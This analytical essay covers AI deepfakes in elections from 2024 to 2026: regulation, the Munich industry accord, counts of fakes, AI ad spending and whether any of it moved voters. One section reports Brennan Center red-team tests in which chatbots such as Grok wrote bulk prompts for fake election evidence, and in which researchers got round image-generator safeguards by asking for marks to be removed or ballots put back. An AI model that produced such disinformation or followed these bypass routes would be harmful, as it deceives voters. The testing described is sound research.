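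The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. EU lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act in an amendment that came into force in July, several months after Grok users produced huge numbers of sexualised images. A company can break this rule by supplying the tool, whereas most American laws apply only once someone publishes an image.

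These differences have more to do with the type of harm than with the quality of the campaigning. A court can identify the victim of a sexual deepfake, and few people defend a right to make one. To regulate political deepfakes, lawmakers have to separate deception from satire, and they are often the targets of that satire. On this evidence, the sexual images Leahy started from were a better entry point than elections for getting duties imposed on developers.

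### What companies promised in Munich

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, 20 companies made promises of their own in an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. The signatories included developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Stability AI, and platforms such as Meta, TikTok and X. ElevenLabs signed less than a month after the Biden robocall. Midjourney, one of the most popular image generators, did not sign.

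The companies promised to assess the risks of their models, work on watermarks and other signs of origin, try to detect deceptive election content, and respond appropriately when they found it. They did not promise to stop their models from making it. The accord had no penalties, and each company could decide what was appropriate. But it included developers, whom nearly all the state laws left out at the time.

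A few weeks later, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate and misinformation, tested four image generators with 40 prompts about the American election. *Fake Image Factories*, their report, found that the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. Three of the four tools belonged to companies that had signed the accord. However, OpenAI refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the vote, according to Greene (2025). That number shows that a filter was working, but it doesn't measure how many requests got through.

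By 2026 there was little public sign of the accord. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, said its website seemed to have disappeared and companies had stopped reporting on their progress. He thought a changed political environment had let them "off the hook". The accord covered the 2024 elections, so a company that did nothing for the midterms wasn't breaking it.

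### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center tested what safeguards remained in a main study between February and August 2026, then repeated part of it in October. Norden, one of the study's seven authors, explained the method to Hendrix in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the later results.

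The researchers began by posing as people who believed that American elections were rigged. They gave six chatbots false claims about voting machines, mail ballots and voting by non-citizens, based on election deniers' social media posts. All six rejected every conspiracy theory, even when the researchers pressed them repeatedly. The chatbots were less reliable on details, and half their answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

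The researchers then asked for fake evidence to support the same theories. All the chatbots gave advice on making such content convincing, but most refused to write 100 prompts for producing it in bulk. Grok wrote them after stating that its rules did not list election disinformation as disallowed. The researchers entered these prompts into image, video and audio tools, and every tool produced some convincing fakes. One fake image showed a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, and another showed a raid on a voter registration drive.

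Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, concluded that people could easily bypass AI companies' safeguards. A slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark saying it was fictional, but the faster version removed the mark on request. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail. The researchers then uploaded the result to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the ballots back when asked.

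Finally, the researchers showed the chatbots the fakes and asked whether they were authentic. Most of the chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had made, and some made up events to explain the pictures. Norden said that after the California labelling rules took effect, only Gemini checked the hidden data and improved. These results weaken one of Judge Mendez's arguments against AB 2839. Chatbots can correct a familiar rumour in text, as he had been told Grok was doing, but they are poor at recognising the deepfakes that AB 2839 was about.

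When the researchers repeated the image requests in October, three companies' tools had changed noticeably:

| Company | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT sometimes made realistic fakes | ChatGPT drew cartoons instead, and its slower version refused the fake memo |
| Google | Gemini put a visible watermark on its images | Gemini no longer did |
| Meta | Meta AI refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Meta AI made it, with some garbled text |

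Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one of the companies behind six image generators had made real safety improvements. Two companies loosened their safeguards and one tightened its own, so the headline overstates the change. The tests measured what determined researchers could get the tools to do, not how often the public makes such images or believes them.

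Still, they are good evidence about voluntary safeguards. Every chatbot resisted false claims in text, so companies can do careful work on elections without a law forcing them to. But Google and Meta loosened their image safeguards in the months before a national election, and no rule stopped them. Google could drop its visible watermark and still comply with the California law, which requires only the hidden one. OpenAI's change is the most useful for the argument about developer duties. A cartoon of a politician or a stuffed ballot box can still make a political point, but few people would mistake it for a photograph. A developer can therefore prevent many deceptive images without refusing satire, which makes a duty to take "reasonable steps" look more practical than it did for voice cloning.

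### Developer duties beyond deepfakes

Developers of the most advanced models now have some legal duties concerning catastrophic AI risk, but these did not come from deepfake laws. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Negotiators agreed on this requirement in December 2023, the month before Leahy's interview with TIME. ControlAI had campaigned for it directly by opposing an exemption for foundation models.

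In California, Wiener returned with a weaker bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York passed a similar law at the end of 2025. Supporters of these laws talked openly about the dangers of advanced AI. The duties have little in common with deepfake rules, since a company could meet all of them and still sell a tool that generates fake speeches by presidents.

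None of the deepfake laws requires cloud companies to check who is renting their hardware and why, the duty that would have helped most with a cap on computing power. SB 1047 would have required these checks for customers renting enough computing power to train one of the largest models, but Newsom vetoed it. The nudification ban and the labelling rules apply to developers, and future lawmakers could cite them as precedents, but both are about synthetic media.

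The strongest sign that deepfakes worked as an entry point is that some of the campaign's allies later supported at least one bill on catastrophic AI risk, SB 1047, which failed. In September 2024, Garrison Lovely reported in The Verge that SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, both members of the deepfakes coalition, had written to Newsom urging him to sign it. Neither had done much on catastrophic AI risk before. The coalition may have introduced them to the issue, though actors had their own reasons to want AI companies regulated after striking over the technology in 2023.

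## What synthetic media did in elections from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, researchers and journalists who catalogued AI fakes in elections around the world found dozens of cases, far fewer than many people had expected. In 2026, AI was a routine campaign tool in the United States, where political groups spent well over $100 million showing voters ads made at least partly with it. Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed who won any of these elections, though hardly anyone could measure an effect on votes. There is even less evidence about how deepfakes affected trust.

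### The 78 cases of 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had doubted the warnings in 2023, and in late 2024 they checked their forecast in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every entry in WIRED's database of known uses of AI in that year's elections worldwide, and determined what each person had used AI for and whether they had meant to deceive anyone. They counted a fabricated clip of a candidate saying something they never said as deceptive, but not parody, a speech that a campaign had openly translated with AI, or a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter's question.

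They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Most often, candidates or their supporters were using AI to campaign, and in 19 of 22 such cases they seemed to want better materials, not to mislead anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed what he wanted to say at meetings with voters and openly used a clone of his voice to read it aloud. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams using fake videos of politicians, and 35 were attempts to deceive people about politics.

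Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost to make without AI, by hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to show a hired actor and use no AI.

This is good evidence that the known fakes of 2024 did not depend on AI. It is weaker evidence about someone who wants thousands of slightly different fakes, because hiring people to make each one would soon become expensive. In *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua, Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen said that people could get past content moderation by altering a post a little each time until some versions got through. The 78 cases don't test this, because the database lists individual incidents.

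Classifying uses as deceptive or harmless also requires judging intent. A voter who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot is misinformed even if no one meant to deceive them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this problem, but their headline figure doesn't account for it.

### Other counts from 2024

The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, listed 133 deepfakes related to the 2024 elections. It started collecting in September 2023, so it covered a longer period than WIRED did. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, looked only for viral items. It found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined.

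The News Literacy Project, a media literacy group, catalogued false claims about the US election and found seven "cheap fakes" made without AI for every item made with it, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during the year's major elections.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
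| WIRED | Known uses of AI in elections worldwide | 78, half of them without deceptive intent |
| German Marshall Fund | Deepfakes related to the 2024 elections worldwide | 133 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI fakes in the British election | 16 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI fakes in the EU and French elections | 11 |
| News Literacy Project | Misinformation about the US election | Seven cheap fakes for each AI item |
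| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation in major elections | Less than 1% AI content |

The last two results can both be right because they measure AI's share of different totals. The ratio of seven to one makes AI about an eighth of a total that includes only AI items and cheap fakes. Fact-checkers on Facebook and Instagram also deal with false statements in plain text and genuine photographs with false captions, so AI would be a smaller share of their work. Meta also had an interest in a low number, because it owns the platforms and develops AI models.

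Fakes made without AI were often as damaging as anything made with it. One video used actors to falsely accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run, and another slowed down one of her speeches so that she seemed to slur her words. Sometimes a single post mixed several kinds of material. When Donald Trump suggested that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, he shared AI-generated pictures of young women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts alongside real photographs of a supporter who owned one. Researchers counting deepfakes have to classify such a post as AI or not AI, even though its false message depended on all the material together.

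### India and Indonesia

In India, which held the largest election of 2024, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by even more than in the United States. One Indian fact-checking organisation reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes. One of the edited items was a clip of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win, with the word "not" cut out. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

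Indians made and shared a great deal of synthetic media. A trader in Jaipur told NPR (2024) that friends had forwarded him AI-generated memes on WhatsApp. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, people there used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information. A meme that ridicules a politician may influence people who know it is artificial, but researchers who count only deceptive items will miss it.

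Indonesia is a clearer example of campaigns using AI without needing to deceive anyone. The political party Golkar posted a video in which Suharto, the country's longtime dictator, endorsed its candidates. Suharto died in 2008, so an informed viewer would know the endorsement was artificial. Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, campaigned for president with AI-generated cartoon versions of himself that made him look likeable. Prabowo, who is Suharto's former son-in-law, had Golkar's support and won the election.

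His victory after an AI campaign isn't evidence that the AI helped elect him. Some journalists made a similar inference when they concluded that the fake audio decided the Slovak election. A cartoonist could also have drawn a likeable general cheaply. The Indonesian case does show that the most prominent AI material in an election may be open propaganda, which neither a ban on deception nor a list of deceptive deepfakes would cover.

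### What the counts miss

All of these counts are incomplete. Journalists and fact-checkers find fakes that spread in public, in languages they read, and in countries where they work. They see much less of what people send each other on WhatsApp or Telegram, even though many voters in India and elsewhere receive political material through private messages. The totals of 78 and 133 for all elections worldwide in 2024 therefore include only cases that attracted attention and are not estimates of how many fakes existed.

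Databases also omit fakes that nobody has recognised, so the most convincing ones are the most likely to be missing. An undetected fake could in principle have fooled many people. A widely seen fake of a leading candidate is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because candidates usually know what they did not say. That is little reassurance about an invented crowd or polling station, where there may be no such person to notice the fake.

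The counts may also overstate how common AI was relative to cheap fakes. So many people expected an "AI election" that reporters looked hard for AI fakes, while nobody had the same reason to record every misleading crop of a photograph. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the small total could mean either that deepfakes were a smaller problem than people had feared or that many entries were missing.

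In these counts, a picture that a few hundred people saw also carries the same weight as a robocall placed to thousands of voters. To judge how much synthetic media voters encountered, researchers would need to know how often people saw each item, and platforms rarely publish that.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Paid advertising is easier to track, because firms already monitor what campaigns air and estimate what they spend. In May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who study American election ads, began publishing a running count of ads made with AI. The count covered broadcast television, internet-connected television and online ads, and used spending estimates from the tracking firm AdImpact.

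| Date | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads from Republicans or their allies | Share of ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | Over 70% |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the September figures come from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reported the October count, which runs to October 11, in the Fortune article *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

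After the election the total reached $187 million, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Deck, summarising an article by the fact-checking journalist Loreben Tuquero, described the total as more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. That fits the Wesleyan researchers' figure of less than $50,000 for that cycle.

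These sums are what sponsors paid to show the ads, which may have cost very little to make with AI. The totals exclude videos that campaigns post on social media without paying to promote them, and some of the most notorious fakes of 2026 spread that way.

The researchers counted any ad made or improved with AI, which Rogelberg notes could mean anything from an artificial handshake used in place of stock footage to a candidate's likeness. The number of deepfakes among the 220 ads could therefore be far lower. The researchers also said they were certainly missing ads in which AI was hard to spot. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said they could catch an obvious fake, such as a Republican candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back, but not subtler uses.

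Some of the growth probably came from better searching. In May the team relied mainly on news reports, AdImpact's findings and ads with an AI disclaimer, and its staff had only just started looking through ads themselves. By September they were flagging suspicious ads and checking them. Better searching may also explain some of the apparent decline in labelling. Ads that disclose their use of AI are the easiest to find, so they would have been overrepresented in the first count, and the unlabelled share would have risen as the search improved even if campaigns had changed nothing. The researchers called their AI tracking "a new line of analysis" in 2026, so they may not have examined the 2024 ads as thoroughly.

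Even so, better searching can't explain a rise from almost nothing to well over $100 million. Twenty of the 33 ads in the May count had first appeared since the beginning of April, so campaigns were adopting AI quickly. Fred Davis, who runs a political advertising firm in Hollywood, called 2026 "the year of the AI election", according to Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, an article on the left-wing site Truthout. But the $19.7 million in the May count equaled only about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that campaigns and outside groups had spent on advertising in races for Congress and governor.

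Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Fortune that Republicans used AI more because their party viewed the technology more favourably. The imbalance is larger than any of the 2024 catalogues had suggested. It also matters for interpreting the results, because the party that bought most of the AI ads lost the election.

Many of the ads put an opponent in an invented scene. One showed Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, walking with Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, and reminding him not to say "affordable". Walker reports that the ad had no disclaimer. Xinhua describes another in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughed at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Republicans also used such ads against one another, including one that showed James Fishback, a candidate in the Republican primary for governor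 of Florida, hosting a party for Iranian leaders.

The typical sponsor of these ads in 2026 was a campaign or political group operating openly, often months before the vote, and many viewers must have recognised the videos as artificial. In 2023, forecasters had mostly worried instead about an anonymous forgery that would appear just before the vote and fool everyone, as in Slovakia.

### The deepfakes of James Talarico

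James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. In the spring, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI videos mocking him within several days. In one, according to PolitiFact, a lifelike Talarico praised Jesus as "a radical feminist" while a woman hurried three children past and warned them not to make eye contact. Another showed him singing in a dress, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), which describes the group as aligned with Trump. At least one of the six drew millions of views. Texas bans deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, so the ban did not apply to these videos.

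The Republicans' Senate campaign committee used a subtler video, in which an artificial Talarico read out tweets presented as his own. The video carried an AI label, but Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told the Californian television station KEYT that the small, faint text in the bottom right-hand corner was not adequate disclosure, and that he had missed it himself on first viewing. He thought the video could reasonably be called deceptive even if Talarico had written every word, because watching a candidate say something affects people differently from reading it. The video is a difficult case for any definition of a deepfake because the statements could be accurate even though the performance was invented.

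Talarico's opponent, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, went further in his own campaign ad, which showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue about God and gender. Talarico called the ad a lie and said he had tried to ban deepfakes through legislation.

Talarico won. He had been among the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, according to Javaid's NPR report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

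### Whether synthetic media changed votes

Most people who reviewed the 2024 elections concluded that AI had little effect on the results. VICE summarised the Alan Turing Institute's research as finding almost no evidence of an impact. In *‘Not the AI election’*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2024) reached a similar judgment about the American campaign. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that, as far as they knew, AI misinformation had mattered much less than feared in every country that had voted so far that year. Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024) reported little clear-cut evidence of an effect, but added that some experts thought the full story was not yet known.

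The caution is justified, because these reviews report no evidence of an effect, and almost nobody collected data that could have shown one. As with the Slovak audio, researchers rarely knew who had seen a fake or how those people would otherwise have voted. They can't simply compare viewers with everyone else, because a voter who sees an AI attack on Talarico may well follow Republican accounts and have decided against him long before.

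An experiment solves this problem by showing the video to people chosen at random, but it needs a very large sample. Suppose a race is close to even and a fake moves one viewer in a hundred from one candidate to the other. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 39,000 people who had seen the fake and 39,000 who had not to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Ordinary election polls question one or two thousand people. A one-point shift could therefore decide a close race and easily go unnoticed.

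Experiments can more easily measure what people believe just after watching a video. The Express Tribune (2026) cites a 2025 study in the Journal of Creative Communications, which found that people struggled to identify deepfake videos and that the misinformation affected their opinions. Based on such research and their own experience, political strategists and experts said in May 2026 that AI ads appeared to work. But an opinion reported minutes after a video may not last until election day, by which time a voter has seen hundreds of other ads and heard the target's reply.

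Synthetic media may also influence viewers who know it is fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad may still make people feel more negatively about that person. If so, labeling an ad like Paxton's would not remove its whole effect. O'Connor was describing a possibility, though, and did not measure this effect in the midterms.

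The mood had changed by the end of November, when NPR reported in a headline that the ads "didn't sway voters". Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try. The results give NPR's claim some support, since Republicans and their allies bought most of the AI ads but lost heavily and failed to stop a candidate they had attacked with deepfakes for months.

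But a lost election doesn't prove that the ads had no effect. They may have reduced Talarico's vote without changing the result, or they may have angered people and helped him. Republicans might also have relied most on AI attacks in races that were already going badly for them. The Texas result is strong evidence against one prediction from 2023, that fakes would be powerful enough to decide elections, because a Senate candidate faced repeated, realistic and well-funded deepfakes in a large state and still won. It is much weaker evidence against a small effect, which might have changed the result of a closer race.

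### Trust and the liar's dividend

Fakes can do damage without changing votes if they make people doubt what is true. NPR's review of 2024 quotes the view that AI had polluted the information around elections until "people just started to give up". Ridout similarly told Rogelberg that voters in 2026 might be tempted to believe nothing. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. These expert opinions are plausible, but they don't measure any change in voters' behavior.

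Polls show that people were worried. In a March 2026 Marist University poll, 85% of Americans said AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. In a 2023 poll, 58% expected AI tools to increase false information in the 2024 campaign. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone can expect AI content to spread some misinformation without expecting the total to rise.

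The Marist pollsters finished on 4 March, before most of the year's AI ads had appeared, so those ads can't have caused most of the worry. It may have come from fakes that people had already seen online, years of warnings, or a broader dislike of the technology. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, only 10% of Americans said that AI was having a positive impact on society. To separate these causes, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly and test whether they had become less willing to believe genuine recordings. Asking people whether they are concerned doesn't distinguish the healthy scepticism that OpenAI had called for in 2019 from the resignation that Ridout feared.

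Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that the liar's dividend worried him more than the chance that fakes would fool people. Its best-known example in an American election came in August 2024, when Trump falsely claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a large crowd at an airport near Detroit. Thousands of people had been there, and reporters had filmed them. A leading politician had tried to use the liar's dividend, but the episode doesn't show how many people believed him, or whether those who did would have accepted some other excuse.

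The 2024 catalogues are little help in assessing the liar's dividend, because an authentic recording that a politician falsely calls AI-generated would not belong in a deepfake database, nor would one that a newspaper withheld because its editors could not rule out forgery. A country could therefore have few recorded deepfakes and still have a serious problem with the liar's dividend.

Fakes also take up candidates' time. Ridout expects candidates to spend more time combating misinformation and less explaining what they would do in office. Talarico had to tell voters that he had never said the words in Paxton's ad. Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for Congress in Wisconsin, sent her Republican opponent, Derrick Van Orden, a demand to stop after he posted a series of AI ads about her. The time spent responding is easier to document than a loss of trust, though candidates had to answer false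 attacks long before AI.

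## Why the effect on voters was smaller than predicted

There are three main explanations for why AI fakes had so little visible effect on election results. One is that what people want to believe and what reaches them limit the influence of misinformation, so making fakes cheaper to produce changes little. Another is that the early warnings prompted precautions that worked. The third is that the tools weren't good enough yet, or that campaigns feared a backlash if they used them.

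The 2026 midterms are a useful test, because the generators were better, campaigns used them far more, and federal rules were still few.

| Explanation | What it led people to expect in 2026 | What it implies for later elections |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and distribution limit misinformation | Many more AI fakes with little more effect | Better generators matter little unless AI also finds its own audience |
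| Precautions worked | More harm where safeguards had lapsed | Governments and companies should keep the safeguards |
| Tools were poor or campaigns were afraid | More use and more effect | The warnings were early, not wrong |

The explanation about demand and distribution fits the midterms best, but it is mainly about how much effect each fake has. Precautions and fear of a backlash may still explain why people made so few fakes in 2024.

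### Demand and distribution

Kapoor and Narayanan treat misinformation as a market. The suppliers are people who earn money from clicks, partisans, and governments that run influence operations. AI reduces their production costs to almost nothing, but it doesn't create new demand. People look for claims that fit what they already think and check those claims less carefully than others, and some knowingly pass on false ones. People who don't already agree with a claim are very hard to convince. Additional fakes therefore compete for the attention of people who mostly support the side the fakes would help, and who accept crude fakes as readily as polished ones.

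A fake can change a vote only if the right person sees it, pays attention, believes it and cares enough to act on it. AI helps little with most of these steps. Simon and Altay cite research finding that false and inflammatory content reaches mainly a small fringe who seek it out. They also argue that the source matters more than picture quality, so a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more influence than a flawless one from an unknown account.

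Changing a vote is the hardest step, and research on campaigning suggests that voters are much harder to move than some warnings about deepfakes implied. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Their own nine experiments gave the same average. In another study that Simon and Altay cite, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

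These studies are strong evidence about ordinary campaigning but weaker evidence about a shocking forgery. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues point out in *Generative Propaganda* (2025) that a single piece of information has sometimes reversed a politician's fortunes. They also dispute that distribution is much of an obstacle for well-funded campaigns, which can hire influencers, pay content farms for posts, and message voters directly on encrypted apps.

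Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their argument may apply best to close, polarised races in which both sides can already reach voters. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available. Local elections are one example, and researchers know little about them. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* describes a project to collect AI material directly from political consultants, partly because the press had focused on deepfakes of national politicians.

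In 2026, political groups paid $187 million to show people ads that may have cost very little to make. This supports the view that reaching voters costs more than producing the ads. Paid ads also reach people who never looked for them, which avoids the problem of low demand. The sponsors still had no visible success, which suggests that the main difficulty was persuading voters.

But AI ads were a small part of what voters saw. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put total ad spending at more than $7 billion by late October, so AI ads accounted for less than 3% of it. The midterms therefore can't show what would happen if most political advertising used AI.

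### Precautions

The warnings led to action in 2024. American intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign influence operations that were experimenting with AI, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Late in the presidential campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions. In Taiwan, where people could already be imprisoned for sharing a deepfake of a candidate, fact-checkers trained the public to recognise AI fakes.

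The best evidence that such measures changed anyone's behaviour comes from Daepp and colleagues, who interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an Indian AI company, told them he had stopped making deepfakes after a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a scandal and the prime minister said deepfakes should be banned. Jadoun later joined other technologists in a pledge to be open about their use of AI, and put a visible watermark on his work. Several other founders said they had turned down "unethical" requests because of legal concerns.

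Indian fact-checkers also saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs' software after the company introduced a fee of $1 a month. The fee was trivial, but paying it linked a clone to an identifiable account. This is encouraging for supporters of developer obligations, because the fee worked as a deterrent without requiring the company to judge anyone's speech. It won't deter everyone, since the magician who cloned Biden's voice used a service that already required a credit card.

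The interviewees may have exaggerated how ethical they are, and Daepp and colleagues did not interview people who made political content in Taiwan. The researchers also found that the law did little to deter anonymous groups or people abroad, and that technically skilled users ran open-weight models on their own computers to avoid companies' safeguards.

By the midterms, some of the precautions had weakened. The companies' Munich accord had lapsed, and researchers could easily get around the safeguards on image generators. Federal law did not regulate AI in political ads (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, El País). More states had rules than in 2024, but *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) described these rules as a patchwork that left many ads with no disclosure.

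Sponsors used AI far more in 2026 than in 2024, but nobody has shown that it changed a result. This is evidence against the claim that precautions alone stopped deepfakes from deciding elections, because if that were true, 2026 should have gone much worse than 2024. Precautions may still have kept the number of fakes low in 2024, or the state laws and remaining safeguards may have prevented some harm in 2026.

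OpenAI's action against an Iranian operation is one case where a precaution clearly had an effect. According to Ahmed, the company reported in October 2026 that it had stopped operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some legitimate outlets had published the stories, which partly solved the operatives' problem of finding an audience. OpenAI could intervene because the operatives were using a service it controlled. The case doesn't show whether the stories influenced any readers, but it suggests that companies should keep looking for such operations even if most fakes achieve little.

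### Unready tools and fear of a backlash

Poor technology is a weak explanation for the small effect in 2024. By the end of that year, people could no longer reliably tell AI faces and voices from real ones, and the Biden robocall needed only a convincing voice. Convincing video was harder to make. Campaigns' lack of skill with AI may have mattered more. Higher Ground Labs, a Democratic-aligned group, found after the 2024 election that most campaign teams used AI for routine jobs such as drafting emails and organising events. Many staff members didn't know how to do more with it.

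Both obstacles were smaller in 2026. AFP's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) called an attack ad against a Senate candidate "hyper-real", and campaigns clearly had people who could produce such videos. If poor tools had been the main reason for the small effect in 2024, the midterms should have shown clearer signs of an effect.

Supporters of this explanation can reply that campaigns are still learning. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reported that data AI companies gathered during the midterms would help aim future ads at very specific audiences. That may happen, but people have expected the next tool to be decisive before. Kapoor and Narayanan recall similar fears when Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023, and a 1912 American bill that would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent. If supporters always point to the next election,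 they need to specify what result would count against their explanation.

Fear of a backlash has better support. Daepp and colleagues found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious in order to protect themselves. Some added labels, but more often they chose a cartoonish or exaggerated style that nobody would take for real. The researchers sorted AI portrayals of candidates by whether the AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering:

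| | AI is obvious | AI is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Songs in a candidate's cloned voice | Speeches dubbed into other languages with the candidate's permission |
| Hostile | Opponents' faces swapped into a comic film scene | Speeches altered to add controversial statements |

Only the last of these matches what most people had feared, and it was uncommon. Influencers had spent years building audiences and could lose their income if someone caught them lying. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, said the industry was so small that he would not get work if he were caught.

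Creators also lost very little by being open about using AI. The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said he deliberately made a candidate's image look "cartoony", and that viewers who understood its message didn't mind that it was artificial. The finding therefore explains why there was little deception, but it doesn't show that AI had little influence. It also helps explain why sexual deepfakes and scams, whose makers are often anonymous and have no public reputation to protect, spread so much more widely than political fakes.

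American campaigns were much less cautious about AI by 2026. Most of their AI ads had no disclaimer, though many were obviously artificial. Fear of a backlash can explain why campaigns used so little AI in 2024, and perhaps why much of what they used was openly artificial, but not why their much heavier use of it in 2026 had no visible effect.

### What developer duties could have achieved

The argument about demand also applies to developer obligations. In the News Literacy Project's count for the 2024 American election, there were seven cheap fakes, made without AI, for each AI item. Even a law that completely stopped developers' tools from making election deepfakes would not have prevented those seven of every eight fakes.

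A perfect law would have blocked both AI fakes. But Kapoor and Narayanan found that anyone could have made such fakes cheaply without AI. If people had remade half of the blocked fakes this way, one of the two would have returned, leaving 15 of the original 16. The law would then have reduced the total by one sixteenth, or about 6%.

More generally, let *r* be the number of cheap fakes for each AI fake, *b* the share of AI fakes that the law blocks, and *s* the share of blocked fakes that people remake without AI. The total then falls by

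*b*(1 − *s*) / (*r* + 1).

| Cheap fakes per AI fake | AI fakes blocked | Blocked fakes remade | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, as in the US count | 100% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 7 | 100% | None | 12.5% |
| 7 | 100% | 90% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 20, roughly as in Bangladesh | 100% | 50% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 0, if every fake uses AI | 100% | 50% | 50% |

At the American ratio of cheap fakes to AI fakes, no duty on developers could have removed more than an eighth of the fakes, even if nobody had remade any. A real law would have removed fewer, because people could have kept using open-weight models they had already downloaded. The ratio matters most, however, and it may have changed a great deal since 2024. If AI fakes become as common as cheap fakes, the same law would remove a quarter of the total.

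The calculation gives every fake equal weight, but some reach far more people than others. If the average AI fake had seven times the audience of the average cheap fake, AI would account for half of all views. The law would then have cut views by a quarter, assuming the remade fakes kept their audiences. The total also leaves out false statements in plain text. AI made up less than 1% of the election misinformation that Meta's fact-checkers identified, so by that measure the cut would have been less than half a percent.

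Nor does the calculation cover the liar's dividend, which might shrink if people knew that AI tools refused to make fakes of politicians.

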